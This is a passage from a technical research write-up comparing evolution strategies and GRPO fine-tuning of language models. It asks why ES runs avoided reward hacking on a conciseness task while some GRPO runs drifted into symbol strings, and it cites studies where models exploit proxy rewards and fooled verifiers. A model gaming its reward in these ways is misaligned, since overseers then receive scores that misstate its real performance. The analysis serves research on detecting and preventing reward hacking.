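Up to iteration 1,000, the curves never differ by more than 0.01, which is close to the standard deviation of 0.008 between the real ES runs at σ = 0.0015. Suppose exploits become reachable at a reward of 0.96. On the slow curve, ES would reach that reward after about 2,300 iterations, and on the other curve it never would. A run of 1,000 iterations that ends at 0.92 fits both curves, so we would need a longer run to tell them apart.

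### What happens when training pushes a proxy too far

Researchers knew long before the ES experiments that too much optimization pressure can make a model worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models to predict those labels and serve as proxies.

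Gao and colleagues then raised the proxy reward in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and they used PPO, a policy-gradient method older than GRPO. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell as optimization continued, a fall they call over-optimization.

Each method had its own curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gain in gold reward was approximately

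best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The next table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-n and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | n needed | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
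| 4 | 148 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| 20 | over a billion | – | 0.90 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.39 |

At a KL divergence of 9, d is 3. Best-of-n gives 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.30 and is well past its peak, while reinforcement learning gives 3 × (0.5 − 0.22) = 0.84 and is still improving. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much two methods have optimized. When they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike.

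The same warning applies to ES and GRPO. We cannot infer from the low KL divergence of ES at σ = 0.001 that it optimized less than GRPO, or from an equal number of iterations that it optimized as much. Proxy reward is a better measure, though an imperfect one. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n.

### How the curves have held up

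Later work supports the general pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They added the amount of data to the picture. If M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

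Extra KL divergence stops helping once K exceeds roughly ln M, and more data raises the ceiling only slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 40%. The dependence on data fitted their measurements well, but they tested it only by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, not by training a model's weights against the proxies.

Wang and colleagues report a similar failure in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. But the gold reward does not always rise before it falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes best-of-n experiments in which the true reward fell from the start, and others in which it fell or stayed flat before suddenly recovering.

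GRPO can also produce a straight decline. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an automatic checker accepted 69.5% of a model's answers before GRPO training and 99.4% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Training used only 320 sampled responses, and all five runs showed the same pattern. More than half of the accepted answers were hacks before training, so the model did not have to discover how to hack during it.

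These curves are only a loose guide to the conciseness task, because a correct short answer earns the maximum proxy reward, so the true reward need not fall as the proxy reward approaches that maximum. The curves do show why a run without reward hacking at one level of proxy reward is weak evidence about higher levels.

### Countdown: evidence that ES can optimize hard

If ES were a weak optimizer, it should also do badly on tasks where a high reward requires real solutions. Qiu and colleagues tested this on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. They trained seven models on 200 puzzles for 500 iterations with a population of 30, which comes to 3 million scored responses per model. The reinforcement learning runs stopped after the same number. These runs used PPO, GRPO and Dr.GRPO, a variant that drops some of GRPO's normalization. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 new puzzles, with the best reinforcement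 learning result for each model:

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
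| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES led on every model while using the same settings throughout. Qiu and colleagues say they searched for good settings for each reinforcement learning run, but the search they document covers only PPO and one version of GRPO, with four combinations of β and learning rate. Dr.GRPO and the other version of GRPO, which account for most of the best reinforcement learning results in the table, ran with a software library's default settings.

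Abdi and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Countdown, with GRPO ahead of ES, although they used the same ES code, the same software library for GRPO and the same number of training puzzles (200). Their Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights reached 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with ES, and their Llama model with 1 billion weights reached 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with ES. The Llama result for ES is close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues found, but the GRPO result is more than twice theirs. ES's lead on Countdown therefore depends partly on how well the researchers ran GRPO. On mathematics, ES finished within about four points of GRPO in all six comparisons by Abdi and colleagues, so it was not a weak optimizer there.

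Hoy and colleagues give the clearest evidence that ES can be slower without leveling off lower. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on each of four tasks, with no KL penalty for either method:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 iterations | ES, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
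| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

In chemistry, ES was well behind GRPO after 100 iterations and ahead after 300. Anyone who had stopped at 100 could have concluded that ES levels off at a lower score. But Hoy and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations of ES took 3.7 times as much computation as the GRPO run, and 300 iterations took 11 times as much. ES scored 600,000 responses in 100 iterations, against about 40,000 for GRPO. This gap is larger than the gap in computation because ES skips backpropagation, which takes a lot of computation.

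If exploits follow the same pattern as the chemistry task, ES would reach them with more training. But these tasks reward correct answers, and ES may learn exploits at a different speed.

### GRPO at lower learning rates

The best evidence that optimization pressure matters comes from the GRPO side of the conciseness experiment. Qiu and colleagues trained GRPO with four learning rates and β at 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, using four seeds for each combination. They describe the resulting rewards as follows:

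| Learning rate | Rewards under GRPO |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ | close to the base model at every β |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | higher with β at 0 or 0.01, but still below ES |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | peak near the maximum with β at 0 or 0.01 |

Only the highest learning rate combined with a low β gave average rewards above 0.85. Qiu and colleagues report that this combination also often broke the model's performance, and that it was the one that produced strings of symbols. Hacking therefore appears to depend on the size of the training steps as well as on the method. A developer who had tried GRPO only at 2 × 10⁻⁶ might have seen no hacking because the model had hardly changed.

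*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports the same sensitivity in another kind of reinforcement learning, which encourages varied outputs and has no penalty for moving away from the initial model. Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but 10⁻⁶ led to over-optimization. With a KL constraint, training stayed stable at 10⁻⁶.

ES has its own version of a learning rate. Hoy and colleagues show that, for a reward with a constant slope, the average ES update equals the slope multiplied by

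ασ/σ_R,

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the perturbed models' rewards. Because α was always half of σ in the conciseness runs, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.0015 makes the average step at least 1.5 times as long in this simple model. In the real runs, both the reward and the KL divergence rose.

Qiu and colleagues did not try a noise scale (σ) above 0.0015 on this task, although larger steps were still increasing reward. With GRPO, they raised the learning rate to a value at which some runs broke. A larger σ might have produced hacking under ES too, or made training fail without any exploit.

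But step size can't be the whole explanation. With β = 0.0167 and the highest learning rate, GRPO reached a reward of 0.911 without visible hacking, which is above the average for its clean runs with a smaller penalty. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. That does not seem to fit this case, since the penalized runs had high reward and high KL divergence. Chance could also have played a part. If a quarter of runs at β = 0.0167 ended in hacking, four runs would all be clean 32% of the time.

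### Population size and the type of reward

How strongly ES can optimize the reward also depends on how much information each set of scores provides, which Cho and Han studied in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Their version of ES adds each noise vector to the weights of one model and subtracts it from those of another, so N is the number of pairs of models. The difference between the two rewards shows whether adding or subtracting the noise worked better.

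With a binary reward, each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If both models in a pair get the same number of questions right, the pair gives no information. For a batch of B questions, the probability of such a tie is approximately

q = 1/√(4πBp(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ measures how strongly the two models tend to get the same questions right. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights answering 16 grade-school mathematics questions at a time, p was 0.642 and ρ was 0.625, so the formula gives 0.24. The measured value was 0.22. The chance that all N pairs tie is qᴺ, which is about 5% for two pairs and practically zero for 30.

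Across the 12 combinations of model and batch size that Cho and Han measured, five pairs or fewer were enough to give at least one useful comparison about 95% of the time. With a graded reward, such as the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, one pair is almost always enough because exact ties practically never happen. A population of 30 is therefore unlikely to leave ES without a signal on tasks that the model can already partly do. However, a binary reward gives no hint of an exploit that no perturbed model has yet produced.

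The usual form of ES, which uses z-scores, still failed with two pairs and a binary reward. Accuracy collapsed toward zero on both tasks for all three model sizes. Cho and Han traced this to the z-scores, which are always +1 and −1 when there are only two values. A tiny, accidental difference between the values therefore moves the weights as far as a large one. When Cho and Han used the raw differences instead, none of the models collapsed, and only the smallest model on the mathematics task failed to improve.

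ES slows down on its own when it uses raw reward differences, because the updates shrink as the perturbed models' scores converge. The conciseness runs used z-scores instead, so even a one-character difference could produce a full-sized update. If optimization pressure was low in those runs, shrinking updates were not the cause.

The one exception is when all 30 perturbed models answer the two training questions with "8" and "No". They then all earn the maximum reward, so ES has no difference in reward to follow. A string of symbols of the right length would only earn the same reward. ES could then train for much longer without any push toward nonsense, although it would still move toward an exploit that earned more than a correct answer.

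A larger population could also lead to reward hacking that did not appear in runs with a population of 30. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes a method that allows populations orders of magnitude larger than in earlier work on language models. Going from 30 perturbed models to 3,000 makes the random part of each update about ten times smaller, which may let a developer safely take larger steps and push the reward further.

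### What a comparable reward rules out

Qiu and colleagues stress that ES reached an average reward comparable to GRPO's with β at 0 and 0.01. This rules out the simplest weak-optimization explanation, that ES barely changed the model, as GRPO did at low learning rates. But the comparison does not show that ES optimized as far as the GRPO runs that hacked, because the GRPO averages exclude those runs.

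That comparison also uses test rewards, whereas optimization pressure acts on the training reward. ES could already have reached the maximum reward on its two training questions. However, in the blog post that repeated the ES half of the experiment, the model still missed the target length by about 80 characters in training, which suggests that ES had not reached the maximum.

Even comparing ES and reinforcement learning at equal training reward would not settle when hacking starts. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train eight models on a proxy reward they could exploit, and only two learned to do so. It then fine-tuned models that had not hacked on examples that included some hacks, and all of them learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps of further reinforcement learning. ES runs from one starting model therefore can't show that ES resists hacking, even if none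 of them hack, just as the six models that didn't hack had not shown that reinforcement learning does.

Signs of hacking can also build up before the behavior appears. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, before hacking became frequent, models first became better at judging whether their answers were correct, then at predicting what the proxy would reward, and then at reasoning about exploits. A model saved at iteration 1,000 could therefore show no hacking in its answers and still start hacking if training continued.

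The results on Countdown and mathematics make it unlikely that ES generally levels off far below GRPO. It is harder to rule out that ES would hack the reward if trained longer. In the chemistry runs, ES overtook GRPO only with longer training, and the conciseness runs ended before it was clear whether their reward had stopped rising.

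## Whether evolution strategies keep the model close to its starting point

A KL penalty discourages reward hacking by holding a model near its base model. The ES runs on the conciseness task had no such penalty, and Qiu and colleagues stress that the models still behaved reasonably. Perhaps ES keeps a model close to its starting point anyway. Researchers call an effect like this implicit regularization because it comes from the training method and not from a term added to the objective.

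The low KL divergence of the ES runs at σ = 0.001 fits this idea. But a model can be close to its base model in its weights, in its answers on its training task, or in its answers to everything else, and being close in one way does not guarantee being close in another. A small change to certain weights can greatly alter a model's answers, even though slight changes to billions of weights can barely affect them.

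### Distance in weights

Hoy and colleagues made the most complete comparison. They trained their Qwen model on the four tasks in a row, with 200 training prompts for each. ES ran for 100 iterations per task with N = 30, σ = 0.0015 and α = 0.00075, the same values as in the best conciseness runs. GRPO made about 80 updates per task with eight responses per prompt. Neither method had a KL penalty. After each task, they measured the weight distance from the original model:

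| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

ES moved the model about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did. Other groups found the same pattern with different settings. Ba and colleagues found that ES ended 41 to 44 times as far from the start as GRPO in four models. ES changed the weights by 1.9% to 4.2% of their original length, and GRPO by no more than 0.1%. Abdi and colleagues report that ES had moved about 1,000 times as far as GRPO after 500 iterations.

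So ES does not keep the weights close to their starting values. If anything, GRPO does.

### A random walk through the weights

The predictions in the table come from a short formula that does not contain the reward. To derive it, take a weight that has no effect on the reward, so that the noise added to it is unrelated to the z-scores. In one iteration, ES changes this weight by

(α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_N ε_N).

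Each ε is an independent draw with variance 1, so the sum in the second bracket has variance Z₁² + Z₂² + … + Z_N². The squares of z-scores average exactly 1, so this total is N. The change in the weight therefore has mean zero and variance α²N/N² = α²/N.

The noise is fresh in every iteration, so the variances add up to α²T/N after T iterations. Adding over all d weights gives the expected squared distance:

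(weight distance)² ≈ α²dT/N.

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the right-hand side is 7,500. Its square root is 86.6, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. This kind of motion is a random walk. The distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of iterations, so four times as many iterations only double it, as the first and last rows of the table show.

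A longer test gave the same result. Over 500 iterations of ES, the squared distance grew in an almost perfectly straight line. Its slope was 3.6% below the prediction for the Qwen model and 2.4% above it for a Llama model with 3.2 billion weights. Under GRPO, the distance stopped growing after about 50 updates. The main exceptions under ES were the normalization weights, a tiny share of the total. Many of them moved quickly at first and then stopped.

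Stopping is what one would expect of weights that matter to the reward. In a simplified model of the process, suppose that the reward falls off on either side of some best value. Each iteration then shrinks the distance from that value by a factor γ and adds fresh noise. The variance no longer grows forever but levels off at

(α²/N) × 1/(1 − γ²).

If γ is 0.9, this equals about 5.3 iterations' worth of drift, no matter how long training lasts. Where the reward is flat, γ is 1 and the drift never stops.

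ES therefore corrects random drift only when the drift lowers the training reward. Damage to the model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, does not lower the reward during training on Countdown.

### How so large a move can change so little

The distance is large mainly because there are so many weights. After 100 iterations, a typical weight has changed by α√(T/N), or 0.0014, slightly less than the noise of 0.0015 that ES adds to each weight when it builds a perturbed model. Dailey and colleagues found that noise of a similar size barely changed a base model's average reward on puzzles, so a random drift of this size could plausibly leave a model working too.

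Random changes also tend to cancel out. A typical calculation inside this Qwen model multiplies each of 2,560 numbers by its own weight and adds up the results. Suppose all the numbers are 1 and each weight moves up or down by 0.0014 at random. The total changes by about 0.0014 × √2,560, or 0.07. If all the weights move in the same direction, the total changes by 0.0014 × 2,560, or 3.6. Backpropagation finds changes that push the total the same way, so GRPO can alter an answer while moving the weights a much shorter distance.

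Hoy and colleagues tested this by moving the base model's weights in a straight line toward and past those of each trained model. In the GRPO direction, accuracy on the task rose within about one unit of distance, then fell quickly past the trained model. In the ES direction, it rose gradually over a far longer distance. On MMLU and instruction following, moving in the ES direction did about as much damage as moving in a random direction, while moving in the GRPO direction did more damage per unit of distance. Because a unit of weight distance has different effects under the two methods, GRPO's smaller distance does not by itself show that it disturbed the model less.

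ES and GRPO also changed the model in almost unrelated directions. After training on Countdown, the cosine of the angle between their total changes was 0.0001, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. If ES had made all of GRPO's change plus a random walk, the cosine would have been about 1/87, or 0.011, roughly 100 times larger. Either ES learned the task mostly through different changes, or most of GRPO's change was also unnecessary for the task.

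Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier of poor performance between the two solutions. When they blended the weights of the final ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, the blended models scored close to, or above, what a straight line between the two original scores would predict. They attribute this to most of the difference between the models' weights lying in directions that do not affect accuracy. ES and GRPO can thus end up far apart inside one large region of good solutions. None of the solutions in this experiment involved reward hacking, so we don't know whether hacked solutions lie in the same region.

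### Answers on the trained task

The next table gives the KL divergence, in nats, between the model after each stage of training and the model just before that stage. Each figure is the median of three runs, except that the figures for the other tasks are averages of the three medians.

| Stage | Trained task, ES | Trained task, GRPO | Other tasks, ES | Other tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.200 | 0.381 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
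| Mathematics | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.215 | 0.009 |
| Chemistry | 1.100 | 0.117 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| Reading questions | 0.102 | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.026 |

On the trained task, ES changed the answers less than GRPO in two stages and more in the other two. The chemistry figures are unreliable because single runs ranged from 0.11 to 3.06 under ES and from 0.07 to 3.74 under GRPO.

The comparison also depends on how much each model learned, because a model that learns little tends to change its answers less. In the mathematics stage, accuracy rose by 6.5 points under ES and 2.5 under GRPO, so part of GRPO's low KL divergence there may reflect weaker learning. Countdown is the best test because both methods gained between 52 and 54 points. KL divergence on Countdown averaged 0.21 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO, and every ES run was below every GRPO run.

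This agrees with the conciseness experiment, where KL divergence was lowest under ES at σ = 0.001. Its questions were also on the trained task, meaning they resembled the training questions and had the same reward.

Greedy decoding could explain the advantage. Suppose the base model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 60%. Under greedy decoding, raising the right token to 60% is enough to earn the reward, which gives a KL divergence of 0.08 from the base model. Under ES, raising it further brings no more reward, except by adding a margin against the noise in the weights. GRPO can keep raising the probability as long as the wrong token appears in some samples. At 99%, the KL divergence is 0.86, more than ten times as high. Consistent with this, Ba and colleagues found that during training on grade-school mathematics, the spread of a model's token probabilities on a separate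 science test shrank substantially under GRPO but changed little under ES.

If this explanation is right, ES implicitly regularizes the model on the trained task, but only to a limited extent. In the conciseness runs, raising σ and α by 50% nearly tripled the KL divergence, from 0.274 to 0.813. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights, so the random walk alone would multiply it by 2.25, to about 0.62. The larger gain in reward, or chance, could account for the rest. The low KL divergence at σ = 0.001 therefore depended on step size as well as on the method.

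### Answers on other tasks

ES changed the model's answers on tasks outside the current stage of training more than GRPO did in all four stages. It changed them about three times as much in three of the stages and more than twenty times as much in mathematics, where GRPO hardly changed the model. Hoy and colleagues also divided each run's drift on other tasks by its drift on the trained tasks. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but the size of the gap is very uncertain because there were only three runs per method and the standard deviation for ES was 0.41. One GRPO run was a large exception, in which training on chemistry moved the answers to reading questions by 4.4 nats.

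Some of the drift was beneficial, as the ES models' accuracy in chemistry had risen from 64% to 69% after the mathematics stage, before any training on chemistry. The ES models also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a loss that built up over all four stages. After Countdown alone, the ES and GRPO models were both down by half a point.

Results for the Llama model were less consistent, and each method was run only once. After training on Countdown, the average KL divergence on the other three tasks was 0.110 under ES and 0.139 under GRPO, so ES stayed slightly closer to the base model. Yet ES led to more forgetting. During training on the three later tasks, the ES model's Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, while the GRPO model's rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

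The claim that ES keeps the model's answers close to the base model's is thus weakest outside the trained task. The training reward gives ES no information about most other abilities, so when the random walk changes them, nothing corrects the change.

### Whether the drift causes forgetting

Abdi and colleagues blame the large, widespread weight changes for the forgetting in their Countdown run. The random walk would explain why the HellaSwag score kept falling long after the Countdown score leveled off. The distance formula does not depend on the reward, so ES keeps moving the weights even when the model has nothing left to learn.

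Abdi and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.001), which they suggest kept it from drifting steadily away from the base model. The penalty therefore favored GRPO in the comparison. But it is unlikely to be the main reason GRPO's weights stayed much closer to the base model, since Hoy and colleagues found a gap of about 100 times without a KL penalty.

Ba and colleagues question whether a large weight distance must lead to forgetting. They trained three of their models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five other tasks. With one answer per question, average accuracy changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points under ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points under GRPO with a KL penalty. With 32 attempts per question, all three ES models improved on these tasks. ES did not cause widespread forgetting on either measure. They think the model in the earlier study had overfitted to its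 200 training examples.

The amount of drift offers another explanation. The random-walk formula gives the typical change in each weight, α√(T/N), for every set of runs:

| Runs | α | Iterations | Typical change per weight | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, mathematics | 0.00025 | about 230 | 0.0007 | small and mixed |
| Hoy and colleagues, one task | 0.00075 | 100 | 0.0014 | MMLU down 0.5 points |
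| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 0.0005 | 500 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag about 10% below its best |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 0.00075 | 400 | 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points |
| Conciseness, σ = 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.0029 | not measured |
| Conciseness, σ = 0.0015 | 0.00075 | 1,000 | 0.0043 | not measured |

The weights in the first row moved about a third as far from their starting values as those in the third row. The models and tests differ too much to infer a safe limit from the table. The two groups' results need not conflict, though, because a short run with small steps may do little harm while a long one may do a lot.

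By this estimate, the conciseness runs drifted farther per weight than any run that these groups tested for forgetting. The conciseness runs' low KL divergence on eight simple questions does not rule out damage elsewhere.

Ba and colleagues also tested how much of the change was necessary by resetting every weight in the trained models that had changed by 0.001 or less. This restored 62% to 79% of the changed weights to their original values, but accuracy on the training task moved by less than half a point. They conclude that the gains come from a small set of larger changes.

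This shows that most of the individual changes were dispensable, but the reset shortened the distance by only 6% to 17% because the larger changes account for most of it. A purely random walk would also produce many small changes and a few large ones, so the remaining changes could still have been mostly noise.

### Whether staying close would prevent hacking

Closeness in weights does not explain the conciseness result well. GRPO moves the weights much less than ES in every comparison that reports both, yet only GRPO sometimes hacked the reward. A base model can already write any symbol, so learning to answer "#" may need only a small change to the weights.

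Closeness in answers is more promising. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses KL divergence to limit how much worse a proxy reward can become as a guide. Call the proxy reward minus the true reward the error, and suppose that it always lies within a range of width M. If the KL divergence from the base model is D, the average error can rise above its starting value by at most

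M√(D/2).

For D = 0.21, the average for ES on Countdown, and M = 1, the limit is 0.32. If the error is 1 for an exploit and 0 for any other response, the share of exploits can rise by at most 32 percentage points. For rare exploits, the definition of KL divergence gives a tighter limit:

| Share of exploits in the base model's responses | Highest possible share at a KL divergence of 0.21 |
|---|---|
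| 0.01% | 4% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 30% | 61% |

A model this close to its base model can't answer mostly in nonsense if the base model almost never did. But it can double its use of an exploit that was already common, such as padding answers or agreeing with the user. At a KL divergence of 0.813, the value for the best conciseness runs, the limit in the middle row rises from 13% to 31%. These limits apply to whole responses, but the conciseness estimates average over tokens, so a whole response could differ from the base model by more than those estimates indicate.

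The ES models may have stayed close to the base model because they did not hack, in which case their closeness does not explain the absence of hacking. A KL penalty opposes a move toward an unusual exploit, even one that earns extra reward, but ES has no term that does this.

We also can't tell which of two methods will hack more by comparing how far they can move from the base model. Wahi shows this with three possible outputs, each with a probability of 1/3 under the base model. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. One method can either stay at the base model or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280. Another can either stay or move to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a KL divergence of only 0.013. The second method can hack more despite staying closer, because its move makes the wrongly rewarded output more likely,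 while the first method's move makes it less likely.

Wahi concludes that distance is useful only if it provides information about where the proxy is wrong. The argument is mathematical and includes no new experiments with language models, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a general ranking. The argument applies to any pair of methods, including ES and GRPO.

### The direction of the updates

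The direction of the change in a model's weights might be a better guide to reward hacking than its distance. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem.

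They split the total change in each weight matrix into separate patterns and compared the strongest pattern at step 20 with the strongest at step 80. A similarity of 1 means the pattern's direction stayed the same. In a clean run, the average similarity was around 0.8 in nearly all parts of the network. In a run where the model hacked its reward, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

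Deng and colleagues then tried to prevent the change of direction. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the strongest directions of change, and allowed later reinforcement learning to move the weights only along those directions. They compared this with ordinary training and with two methods that favor flat solutions. The true reward, which they measured without the loophole, was as follows:

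| Method | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All the runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the ordinary run still collapsed. The two methods that favor flat solutions only delayed the collapse. This weakens the case for flatness as a general protection, even though gradient regularization worked well in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues.

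The results suggest that the direction of an update can matter more than its size. But this was a preliminary study of one model and one loophole. The change of direction could also be a result of hacking rather than its cause, because updates will probably change direction whenever a model starts to learn a new behavior, honest or not. The trusted directions also came from clean examples, which a developer may not have for a task that is hard to check.

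ES does not constrain its updates to a trusted direction. Almost all of each update is fresh random noise, and the accumulated change has no single dominant pattern. In a pure random walk, the total change at iteration 20 has a cosine similarity of about √(20/80), or 0.5, with the total change at iteration 80, whether or not the model is hacking. Deng and colleagues included no ES runs, and applying their measure to ES would require first separating the small part of the change that affects the model's answers from the much larger part that does not.

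## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Five explanations could account for the clean ES runs. Weight noise may penalize exploits (smoothing), or ES may rarely come across them (exploration). ES may level off at a lower reward (weaker optimization) or take longer to reach a high one (slower optimization). Finally, ES may keep the model's answers close to the base model's (closeness). All five predict little or no hacking in the conciseness runs, so repeating that experiment would not distinguish them.

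The next table lists tests that would. Unless a row mentions GRPO, the entries describe what should happen under ES.

| Test | Smoothing | Exploration | Weaker optimization | Slower optimization | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower σ, same learning rate | more hacking | less hacking | depends on the reward reached | depends on the reward reached | no change |
| Train until the reward stops rising | no hacking | hacking at scattered times | low final reward, no hacking | hacking once the reward catches up | hacking as KL divergence grows |
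| Compare the intended task at equal proxy reward | ES better than GRPO | ES better than GRPO | no difference | no difference | ES better, but not at equal KL divergence |
| Start from a hacked model | abandons the exploit | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Add weight noise to finished models | hacked models lose more reward | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |
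| Give GRPO the same weight noise | GRPO hacks less | no less hacking | less only if its reward drops | later hacking at most | less only if KL divergence drops |
| Use sampled decoding in ES | little change | more hacking | little change | little change | more hacking if KL divergence rises |
| Enlarge the population | still no hacking | earlier hacking | more hacking if the final reward rises | little change | less hacking |

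Each column assumes that only one explanation is true. If two are true, the results could be mixed.

### Changing how ES trains

In the conciseness runs, Qiu and colleagues set the learning rate α to half of σ, so runs with more noise also took larger steps. A cleaner test would hold α at 0.0005 and vary σ from 0.0005 to 0.002. For a reward with a constant slope, the average update would then stay the same length, because the perturbed models' rewards spread out in proportion to σ and z-scoring removes that difference in scale. The random drift would also stay the same, since it depends on α, not σ. But the smoothing penalty grows with σ², so it would be 16 times as large at σ = 0.002 as at σ = 0.0005.

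Smoothing and exploration predict opposite effects of reducing the noise. Less noise weakens the penalty on sharp exploits, but it also makes a perturbed model less likely to produce an exploit. In the earlier example with "#", cutting the effect of the noise by a third reduced the expected number of exploits from 36 to less than one.

Using sampled decoding in ES training would let rare tokens appear, as they do in GRPO. Sampling would make the scores noisier, so each perturbed model should answer each prompt several times. More hacking would support the exploration explanation, unless KL divergence also rose. KL divergence might rise because, with sampling, ES would gain reward by making correct answers nearly certain. Comparing runs with similar KL divergence would help separate the two explanations.

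A larger population gives ES more chances to find a rare exploit, but each discovery counts for less. If one of N perturbed models finds a very profitable exploit and the others tie, the update moves the weights about 0.5/√N of the way toward it. If each perturbed model has a small probability p of finding the exploit, the expected pull per iteration is

N × p × 0.5/√N = 0.5p√N.

Going from 30 models to 300 therefore makes the pull about 3.2 times as strong and shrinks the random drift by the same factor, so the exploration explanation predicts more hacking and the closeness explanation predicts less.

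The simplest test is to train for longer. It is reasonable to keep doubling the number of iterations until a doubling adds less than 0.01 to the reward. For the two invented curves that looked alike for 1,000 iterations, going from 2,000 to 4,000 iterations adds 0.02 to the reward on the slow curve and nothing on the other.

### Starting from a hacked model

Researchers could take models that hacked under GRPO and train them further on the same reward, some with ES and some with GRPO. ES would not have to find the exploit, and the reward would already be high. Only the smoothing explanation predicts that ES would move the models away from the exploit.

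The researchers would have to check that the model goes back to doing the task. If the proxy reward falls and the answers stay wrong, random drift may have broken the exploit. As a control, they could shuffle the rewards among the perturbed models before each update, which would keep the drift equally large but remove selection by reward.

If ES returns to honest answers and the control does not, that is strong evidence for smoothing. ES keeping the exploit would be weaker evidence against smoothing, because ES follows the local slope and a region of low reward could keep it from reaching an honest solution with a higher smoothed reward.

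### Adding weight noise to GRPO

GRPO can climb the same kind of smoothed objective as ES. At each step, researchers would draw a noise vector ε, sample responses from the model with weights θ + σε, compute the GRPO update for that noisy model, and apply it to θ. If J is the expected reward with sampled responses, the average of these updates follows, apart from GRPO's normalization and limits on step size,

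∇J_σ(θ) = E[∇J(θ + σε)],

which is the gradient of the smoothed objective. GRPO still samples its tokens, so it can still find rare exploits. If it hacks less at the same proxy reward, the weight noise is probably responsible.

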